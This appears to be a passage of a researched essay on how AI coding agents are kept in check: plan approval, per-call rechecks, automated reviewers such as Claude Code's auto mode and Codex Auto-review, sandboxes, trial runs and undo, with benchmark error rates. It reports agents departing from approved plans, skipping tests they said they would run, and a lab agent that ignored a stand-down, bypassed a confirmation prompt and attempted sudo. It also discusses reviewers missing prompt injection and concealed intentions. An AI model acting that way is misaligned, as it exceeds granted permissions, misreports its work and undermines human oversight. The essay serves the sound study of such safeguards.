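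Safiron also labels the plan as a whole, but a person needs to know which step to look at and why. It named the right category for 65% of the risky plans it caught and scored 57% for the correctness of its explanations, so a person would often get a justified warning with the wrong reason. On the dashboard plan, they might then check the charting package and let the agent delete the sales targets.

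Models from 2026 still struggle to find the exact risky step. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on records of 596 agent runs, which averaged 24 steps and involved no attacker. It used F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms into one number, with 100 being perfect. On the 536 artificial runs in the main test, the best model scored about 80 for telling safe runs from unsafe ones, but only about 60 for locating the risky steps. Trained people scored about 90 for locating them. The scoring was generous, since an answer counted as correct if it was within three steps of the right one. In the dashboard plan, a model could have marked the harmless spreadsheet import and received credit for finding the dropped table.

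These were finished runs, so the models' input included what happened after each step. When Wang and colleagues cut each unsafe run off just after its first risky action, the best score for telling safe runs from unsafe ones fell to about 64. Models may detect danger partly from its consequences, which a plan doesn't contain. But plans are usually shorter than these runs and easier to follow.

More detailed categories of failure seem to help some models locate risky steps. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, scored 37 on this task when Wang and colleagues gave it five broad categories, and 51 when they gave it twelve narrower ones. The strongest models gained little or nothing. This is some evidence for checking each step against specific kinds of risk, at least when a smaller model does the screening.

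### When the agent leaves the plan

The main objection is that the agent may not follow the plan a person approved. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied how often coding agents depart from their instructions. Agents based on four models tried to fix real software bugs. The conference version covers 21,120 runs, though Felder and colleagues cite the study as covering 16,991. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and check the fix.

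Liu and colleagues measured compliance in three parts, each with a maximum of 1. Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share that it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan didn't include. The overall score is the geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Suppose an agent finds the code and fixes it, but writes no test and never checks the fix. It has completed two of the four phases, so coverage and order are both 0.5. It did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. Together, these give an overall score of about 0.63.

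The models often departed from the plan, but in different ways. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test that reproduces the bug, especially on easier problems. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but frequently left phases out or changed their order. Devstral-small, a smaller coding model, followed the phases in order but also did work outside the plan. On a harder set of bugs, compliance was 13% lower on average. Liu and colleagues think one cause is that the plan becomes less prominent as the record of a long run fills with files and error messages. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced departures for one model and helped all four fix more bugs.

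These results are only indirect evidence about approved plans, because the plan was a general routine in the agent's instructions that no person had approved. The models were also fairly small or are now old. Most departures were harmless, and the extra work was often running the project's existing tests, which is good practice. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always helpful. An agent that had to stop for every departure would be tiresome to use, because the person would soon be answering constant prompts again.

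Agents also departed from plans that developers had approved. Felder and colleagues checked whether the finished code followed 51 requests that developers had added to their plans. Agents followed 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the built-in modes. In one of the Waypoint failures, the agent sorted a list using a method the accepted plan had explicitly ruled out. Most of the other failures involved tests or checks that the agent had said it would carry out but didn't. Someone who approved a deletion because the plan included a backup would have good reason to worry about such omissions.

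A case at a university lab shows how a departure can become dangerous. Cuadros and Maiga (2026) reconstructed it from system logs in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*. One of the lab's agents, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and had recommended installing a developer tool. The lead researcher decided against it, and a second agent told the first to stand down. Six hours later, the researcher sent the first agent a social media thread about the same tool to discuss. The agent presented the tool as a solution to one of the lab's problems. The researcher replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began at once.

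The agent's first command stopped at a confirmation prompt. The agent reran it with an option that skips such prompts, which installed 107 unwanted components and overwrote the registry that listed the agent's own 17 skills. It then installed a package for the entire machine and tried to set up authentication for it. When that failed, it tried to install system software with `sudo`, but the machine blocked the attempt. Twelve minutes after the thread arrived, the researcher noticed and told the agent to stop. The second agent found the machine-wide package in a routine review, and a forensic review uncovered the rest of the damage days later.

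This case shows how a small, plausible step could lead an agent far beyond an approved plan, although nobody had approved a plan here. A person might have approved "install the tool in the project folder". The agent pursued that same goal throughout, and a summary such as "continue the installation" could have covered every command it tried. But the commands differed in how much of the machine they could affect and what rights they needed. This is a single case in an unusually permissive setup, with contradictory instructions and no controls on shell commands. Still, other agents could plausibly do the same, because trying a more powerful command after a weaker one fails is an ordinary way to solve technical problems.

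### Asking again at the tool call

Supporters of marking the plan therefore need a second check just before each tool call runs. The harness compares the call with the stored approvals. If the call matches an approved step, it runs without another prompt. If the target or scope has changed, the harness shows the person what is different and asks again. It also has to screen calls that match no marked step, because an agent that meets an obstacle can take a dangerous action that was not in the plan.

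In the dashboard example, the person has approved the agent adding two columns to `sales_targets`. Suppose the command fails because the agent's database account doesn't own the table, and the agent tries again as the database's administrator. The table and columns are the same, but the person never approved the use of administrator rights, so the harness should ask. It doesn't need to ask if the agent only changes the name of a log file. The harness would ask in both cases if it compared entire commands character by character, and in neither if it compared only the general purpose of the step.

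Drawing on the lab case, Cuadros and Maiga similarly recommend separate authorisation whenever an agent moves to a higher level of privilege, and they want software to enforce refusals as persistent rules. The stand-down at the lab was only a message, which the agent acknowledged and later ignored. If a person refuses to let the agent open the dashboard to all addresses, the harness should store that refusal as a deny rule. Otherwise the agent could try again an hour later, when a colleague working from home can't connect.

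The harness can handle some of these comparisons with fixed rules, but a model has to judge less obvious changes. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes giving such a model the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete tool call and notes on its effects. The model doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't use it to argue for the action. In this design, the action doesn't run if the check fails or takes too long, and a blocked call ends the task. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) instead describes returning the objection to the agent, which either gives up or proposes a different call that goes through the same check. Repeating the check is essential because the lab's agent also proposed something different after each obstacle.

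Tests of such checks show limited benefits so far. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports that a check during execution corrected 19.9% of an agent's failures and wrongly interfered in only 0.5% of cases. Many of those failures were tool calls that the agent should have made but didn't, so the result is only a rough guide to dangerous actions. *OSGuard* (2026) is more relevant because it adds hazards to computer tasks that an agent could already complete. The agent completed 62.2% of these altered tasks safely, and adding the best available checking model brought only a small improvement.

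The harness can check a command against a stored approval. If the person approved a change to one table and the command names another, this simple check can reveal the difference, even if a model would have judged the command safe.

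## The case for an automated reviewer that rarely asks a person

Stored approvals leave many tool calls uncovered. Supporters of an automated reviewer want a second model to judge those calls and to replace most of the user's own approvals as well. If the reviewer refuses a call, the harness blocks it and tells the agent to look for a safer way to do the job. The user is asked only if the agent can't find one.

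Dangerous calls are rare, and many users get tired of approving harmless commands and switch the checks off. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that nearly half of active command-line users had written their own allow rules for shell commands. Many of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the same habit at OpenAI. A sizable minority of the company's own users let Codex run any command that begins with `python`, and one configuration file let Codex start another copy of itself without restrictions. Without an automated reviewer, commands run for such users would often get no review.

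A model also doesn't tire during a long session. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that for prompt injection and data leaks, the risks are "far lower than the average human reviewer", though a more careful reviewer might do better.

Supporters also want agents to work while nobody is watching. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article Anthropic published about its customers, includes a typical case described by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m., it ran until 5 a.m., and three sets of code changes were ready for him in the morning. Before auto mode existed, he had begun building his own reviewer, in which a small model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack.

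Trębacz and colleagues argue for using a separate model as the reviewer because developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval rule as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should run.

### Three tiers in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented auto mode as a middle path between approving everything by hand and skipping all checks. In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, the harness sorts tool calls into three tiers:

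| Tier | What it contains | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools that only read or search, and calls that match the user's narrow allow rules | Runs at once |
| 2 | Edits to files inside the project folder | Runs at once |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project | Goes to the reviewer |

The harness suspends broad allow rules when a session enters auto mode. It exempts project edits from review because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. Under these rules, the PocketOS agent could have read the file containing the stray token without review, but a shell command that used the token to delete a volume would have gone to the reviewer.

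The reviewer is a classifier, a model that sorts each call into "allow" or "block", and it works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the filter allows the call, it runs. If the filter flags the call, the same model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the call runs. Most calls pass the filter, so the model reasons carefully only about the ones it flagged.

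The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty block rules in four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside |
| Degrade security posture | Turning off logs, installing SSH keys or scheduled jobs |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from outside repositories, searching for usable credentials |
| Bypass review or affect others | Deploying straight to production, changing shared jobs the agent did not create |

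These rules apply to what a call does, however the agent words it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the contents of the script.

### Keeping the agent's explanations out

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's text, because the agent could write a plausible excuse, such as that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes tool results, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to take over the agent.

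Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It caught fewer overeager actions when it also received the agent's text and the tool results. It caught the most when it received only the tool calls, but then it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, a classifier that doesn't see results can't tell whether the agent looked up that identifier or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for better protection against planted instructions.

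### After a refusal

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the small units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed active training runs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

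The harness prompts the user after the reviewer refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, because a wrongly blocked agent usually tries another approach without involving the user.

But it also gives a persistent agent several tries. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of dangerous calls, and an agent makes three attempts at the same harmful result. If the misses were independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The real figure could be much lower, because the misses probably aren't independent. A classifier that recognises a dangerous deletion once will often recognise it again. An agent that follows the instruction and changes its approach also won't make three such attempts.

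### Anthropic's error rates

The 17% figure comes from tests that Anthropic published with the design in March. The tests included artificial attempts to leak data, as well as the ordinary calls and real overeager actions described earlier.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
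| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The filter alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls, and the reasoning stage cut this to about 40. But the two together missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions, while the filter alone would have missed three or four. Anthropic chose far fewer interruptions over a lower miss rate. That choice is easier to defend for a program working on a developer's laptop than for one working on a company's production database.

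With only 52 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases may also be easier than average, because the set contains no overeager actions that everyone overlooked.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and says whether it is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Auto mode is a large improvement over switching off all checks, but it may be worse than reading every prompt carefully. Anthropic advises against using it to replace careful review on high-stakes infrastructure.

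### Consent that does not cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes). The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the shared server. The user's request didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

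This kind of error is hard to remove because the reviewer has to infer from a few words what the user meant. A user who sees the force-push can remember whether they wanted it.

Anthropic has since documented how the classifier should weigh consent. Some rules, including the one against leaking data, apply even if the user asks for the action. The user can override others with a message that describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. According to the guide to permission modes, an approval normally covers one action, so a second force-push needs a new approval.

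Users can also forbid actions in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier should then block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But it finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost if compaction removes the message, as happened with Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

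These rules are sensible, but writing them down doesn't ensure that the model follows them. Under the March instructions, everything the agent chose for itself already counted as unauthorised until the user said otherwise, but the classifier still accepted weak evidence of consent.

### Real sessions and red-team tests

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from real use of Claude Code. Anthropic develops the product, so it has an interest in the results. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the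 user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but that doesn't show that auto mode caused it. Users choose their own mode, and some return to manual approval for their most dangerous work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks each call by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more chances for serious harm, however well their users review them. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so a user can't use them to estimate how likely harm is in an ordinary session.

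At Gusto, about 10% of auto mode sessions since mid-May included a refusal, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. The classifier does intervene fairly often, but some of those refusals may have been false alarms.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for attacks that auto mode would miss. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

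The result on the withheld attacks is the better evidence, since Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to them. Anthropic points out that the 7% is not an estimate for everyday use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

### From optional mode to default

Auto mode began as an option for some customers. On August 14, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, except for users who had already chosen a different default. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Current versions of Claude Code also start new terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, including those for large companies, unless a setting or an administrator overrides it.

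The system has changed too, so the March error rates apply to an older version. The classifier now normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6 and also receives the project's standing instructions. When a command could discard unsaved work, the harness first checks whether any exists and gives the classifier the result. Other designers go further and judge commands by their effects. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), for example, the harness can roll back a blocked command.

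Auto mode now also blocks opening a tunnel that makes a local service reachable from the internet, and deleting a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. Of the examples described earlier, the first rule would have applied to the unprotected test page and the second to the PocketOS volume.

A later change made human involvement even rarer. In March, a session with no way to ask a person ended when it reached the limit on blocked actions. Now the agent keeps working, though the blocked actions still don't run. This helps when a long overnight task hits a harmless obstacle, but it also removes a point at which a badly behaving agent would have had to stop.

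### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released its own automated reviewer for its Codex agent in April 2026. The reviewer depends on a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands inside the sandbox. It must request approval to do anything beyond these limits, such as contacting a website. OpenAI's documentation for the product, *Auto-review*, describes a second Codex agent that answers these requests in the user's place.

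This reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's. It receives the tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. It can therefore check who owns a job before letting the agent cancel it. But it is also exposed to any planted instructions or persuasive excuses in the material it receives.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests. The example does not show whether all 713 approvals were right.

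In separate tests, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections in three categories of attack. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. A few of its refusals there may have been correct, since users sometimes approve things out of habit. Its 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions can't be used to rank it against Anthropic's product, which missed 17%, because OpenAI's cases were artificial and Anthropic's came from real sessions.

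A refusal comes with a reason and an instruction not to seek the same result another way. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one more try, but the reviewer judges it again and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

OpenAI acknowledges that the reviewer only judges requests to act outside the sandbox, so it doesn't catch an agent deleting the wrong files inside the sandbox. Testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. OpenAI therefore doesn't rely on the reviewer alone. Its *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations,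 blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

The most striking evidence against auto mode comes from outside Anthropic. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 requests from DevOps, the work of running and maintaining software. Each request asked the agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The wording ranged from explicit commands to hints such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, the study listed what the agent was allowed to change.

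The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in simulated systems and attempted 253 changes. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 changes that affected something outside the permitted list, a miss rate of 81%.

| Type of change | Outside the permitted list | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project file edits, which skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Changes the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70% |
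| All | 142 | 115 | 81% |

File edits explain part of the difference from 17%. The simulated systems kept their records in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often removed the file's entry from a list called `objects.json`, and auto mode allowed this as an ordinary project edit. Editing a local list wouldn't normally delete anything from a real storage service, so the test probably exaggerates this problem for many projects. The test is more realistic for projects whose files control live systems, such as code that defines a company's servers. Claude Code still exempts most project edits from review.

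Even without those edits, the miss rate was 70%. Anthropic's 52 cases came from everyday work, where an overeager action often stands out. Ji and colleagues deliberately gave permitted and forbidden targets similar names and kept the requests vague. They say their rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's and doesn't contradict it.

The classifier blocked 30% of the forbidden changes it reviewed and 32% of the permitted ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart on these requests. With auto mode on, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% when all checks were off.

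### Rules the user never stated

The broadest requests in the test also left out the word "my". A user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, but the answer key allowed it to cancel only that user's own jobs. Neither the agent nor the classifier could infer that limit from the request.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated how much this mattered by running the same 128 tasks in newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and in Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. The reviewers missed 54% of the forbidden actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. These figures can't be used to rank the reviewers, because each one judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent attempted 24 forbidden actions and Codex's attempted 84.

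Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the missing limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a named user and a named project. The reviewers judged the same actions again:

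| Product | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The starting rate for Claude Code differs from the 54% in the original run because the classifier's answers varied. It missed 13 of the 24 actions in one run, 10 in another and 16 in a third. The large drop after the limits were added is much harder to attribute to chance.

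Much of the 81% therefore seems to reflect missing information rather than an inability to apply a clear rule. The reviewers are still partly at fault, because under Anthropic's standard a target that the agent picks for itself is unauthorised until the user confirms it. A vague request should therefore have led to more refusals or a question.

A more capable model didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Codex's reviewer with a stronger OpenAI model and kept the original requests, the stronger model missed 82 of the 84 forbidden actions, while the usual model missed 77. Trębacz and colleagues, by contrast, had found that stronger models were better at judging both risk and what the user wanted.

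Clear limits don't remove every error either. In one run, Codex's reviewer correctly rated 30 forbidden medium-risk actions as having little authorisation, but approved 16 of them, usually because it rated their effects as small or reversible. A user who said "only my files" would probably not accept that as a reason to act on a colleague's files.

The study also measures the effect of withholding tool results from reviewers. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. In a test of nine models as reviewers, with the limits stated in the request, the models missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations when they couldn't read such results and 4% when they could. Yang and colleagues didn't put planted instructions in the reviewers' input, so the experiment measures the benefit of showing the results but not the risk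 that led Anthropic to remove them.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. But the sentences came from the answer key and listed every limit. Real users will forget some limits and may not know others until the agent runs into them.

This is a problem for a system that rarely asks questions, because often only the user knows the missing rule. Auto mode even encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to clarify. Users can add an ask rule to restore the prompt for particular commands, such as `git push`, but the agent can write the same command in a form the rule doesn't match. The agent could learn the limit directly by asking a question before it starts work, such as whose files it may delete. Yang and colleagues recommend asking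 when the limits are unclear, but they didn't measure how often that would interrupt people.

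## The case for limited access, trial runs and undo

Users can rarely put every limit into words, so some designers prefer to reduce what an agent can damage. If its credentials can't reach the live database, nobody has to decide whether it may delete the database. If a deletion is easy to reverse, a person can review it afterward. PocketOS had neither protection. The same mistake would probably have done little damage if the token had covered only web domains, or if the 48-hour delay on Railway's website had also applied to the deletion.

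These protections also work when nobody can tell from a command what it will do.

### The same command in two workspaces

*Shall We Approve?*, which presents a tool named Caper, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` program looks up the meaning of "clean" in the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. In one workspace, "clean" deletes only the `build` folder, which the second half of the command recreates. In another, it deletes the source code and the project's history. A person or model that sees only the command can't tell which will happen. Reading the Makefile would help, but a Makefile can call a chain of scripts or run a compiled program that nobody can easily read.

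*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports about coding agents and files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or other weaknesses. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's home directory, because that is what an unquoted `~` means in a shell command. In 52 of the reports, part of the cause was a filter that checked a command's wording and missed its effect. For example, a filter that blocks `rm` doesn't stop `unlink`, `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`, which also delete files.

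Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to post about a disaster than a near miss, so these figures don't show how often agents' mistakes are permanent. Most of the harm was overwritten or deleted files, which a recent backup could have restored. The other 17% was leaked secrets, and backups don't help with those.

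In September 2026, a developer described a similar case on Reddit and later deleted the post. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports the developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, which included rebuilding a testing environment. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated junctions, which are Windows links to folders stored elsewhere, as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, traces the deletion to a clean-up script that the agent had written.

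All three accounts rest on the developer's report. If it is accurate, even a careful reader might have approved the script, because the danger lay in where the links led. The deletion damaged the project's Git data so badly that the developer couldn't recover the file history, and other Reddit users criticised the lack of a remote backup. A backup is little use if the agent can destroy it along with the original, as happened at PocketOS.

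### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent from changing the original files directly. A file system is the software that handles every request to read or change a file. YoloFS stores the agent's changes separately, while the agent works as if they had taken effect. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user can commit the changes, which applies them to the original files, or abort, which discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

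YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. If the agent notices a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. Snapshots don't help when a command reads a secret, so YoloFS prompts the user before a command opens files in sensitive places. The rule applies to the file itself, so the agent can't get around it by using a different command.

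In a test of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without it, and needed fewer answers from the user.

With YoloFS, the user still has to decide what to allow, but mostly at the end of the session and based on the actual changes. This is better than a prompt that shows only a command such as `make clean`. After a long session, though, the user may have to find one bad deletion among hundreds of sensible edits.

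### How Caper tries a command first

Caper, which a team at Singapore Management University presented in October 2026, has a model judge the effects of each shell command before the agent continues. It works in five steps:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off and holds back the output. A tracing program records which files the command reads and changes, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts.
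3. Caper condenses this record into a short report. The report lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, output and any reading of protected files such as stored passwords. For small text files, it includes the changed lines.
4. A separate model, the approver, reads the user's request, the session so far, the command and the report. It then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the approver allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

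An allowed command therefore runs only once, and the agent never sees the output of a blocked one. The report is also short enough for a model to read closely. In tests, the median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the median raw record.

In one test, the user asked the agent to update a database with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because data had disappeared and there was no backup. The agent then copied the database and ran only the update script, which left the tables intact.

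### Testing for eight kinds of harm

Caper's developers tested it on *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 716 tasks in realistic software projects where a reasonable request can lead to harm. In some tasks, an attacker has planted instructions in the project's files. Others have no attacker but can be done in either a safe or a dangerous way. The rest contain a warning somewhere in the project, for example that the database the user wants to reset is the production one.

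Fixed rules check the agent's commands and the project's final state for harm, and a model checks for harm that the rules miss. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, caused harm least often, but still did so in 54.7% of runs, not counting those where an agent failed or refused without good reason. Across all the models, the rate was 68.3% on tasks with no attacker and 82.5% on tasks with a warning. The agents could have found the warnings by inspecting the project, so a warning in a project file offers little protection on its own.

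Caper's developers used the 682 tasks that need only a shell. The agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, a newer model that caused much less harm even without approval:

| Kind of harm | Tasks | Harm without approval | Harm with Caper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tampering | 126 | 16.7% | 2.6% |
| Information leak | 104 | 27.2% | 4.3% |
| File-system destruction | 84 | 14.9% | 10.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 82 | 21.6% | 8.1% |
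| Data destruction | 82 | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Privilege escalation | 74 | 14.3% | 4.3% |
| Outbound network | 66 | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| Persistence | 64 | 20.4% | 7.4% |

The highest remaining rates were for destroying data and files, which a snapshot should be best at reversing. Caper discards the snapshot once the approver allows a command, so it can't undo that command's damage later.

### Dangerous tasks and their safe twins

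A reviewer can look effective just by blocking a lot. To check for this, Caper's developers extended 13 tasks from the YoloFS tests into a second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, with 102 dangerous tasks that each have a safe twin. In the dangerous version, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the job but also deletes or overwrites a protected file. The harmful code is in a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. The safe twin has the same request, command and other files, but its tool does only the job, so blocking it is always a mistake.

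Caper's developers compared it with six other systems. Four check the text of commands or requests. The other two were YoloFS and auto mode, and auto mode ran with an OpenAI model as its classifier instead of Anthropic's usual one.

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
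| Four text checkers | 15.0–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 2.0–18.6% | 0–15.7% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Caper had the lowest rate of harm on both benchmarks, by margins too large to be due to chance. The result for YoloFS leaves out the user's final review, which might have caught more of the damage. Without that review, the agent had to judge its own changes, and in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks it never went back to a snapshot. Of those 36 tasks, 33 ended in harm.

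The developers also tested Caper's approver with the full conversation but no report of effects. Harm on YoloFS-Ext rose to 17.6%, and the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked the same share of safe twins. It needed the real effects to recognise harmless commands.

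The benefits may be smaller elsewhere. Caper's developers built YoloFS-Ext themselves, and its hidden damage always appears as soon as the tool runs. A real attacker could write a tool that does no damage when it detects a trial run, or that delays the damage until the next day. The developers also corrected SABER scoring rules that had raised false alarms, such as one that counted a syntax check as running a script. Under the original rules, Caper's rate was 9.0%, which was still the lowest.

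Preventing harm also left more SABER tasks unfinished. With Caper, the share of tasks that ended safely, including justified refusals, rose only from 66.6% to 67.8%, while the share that ended neither safely nor in harm rose from about 14% to about 26%. That is a good trade when the alternative is a lost database, but a user would notice the unfinished tasks in ordinary work.

### Agents that reach for more power

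An agent can't delete anything it doesn't have permission to change. That is the reasoning behind the principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security that each person or program should get only the access its job requires. The rule is harder to apply to an agent whose job changes from hour to hour.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository (code project) the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A read-only token would be safer, but the next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access. Many users will issue one broad token to avoid changing tokens between tasks.

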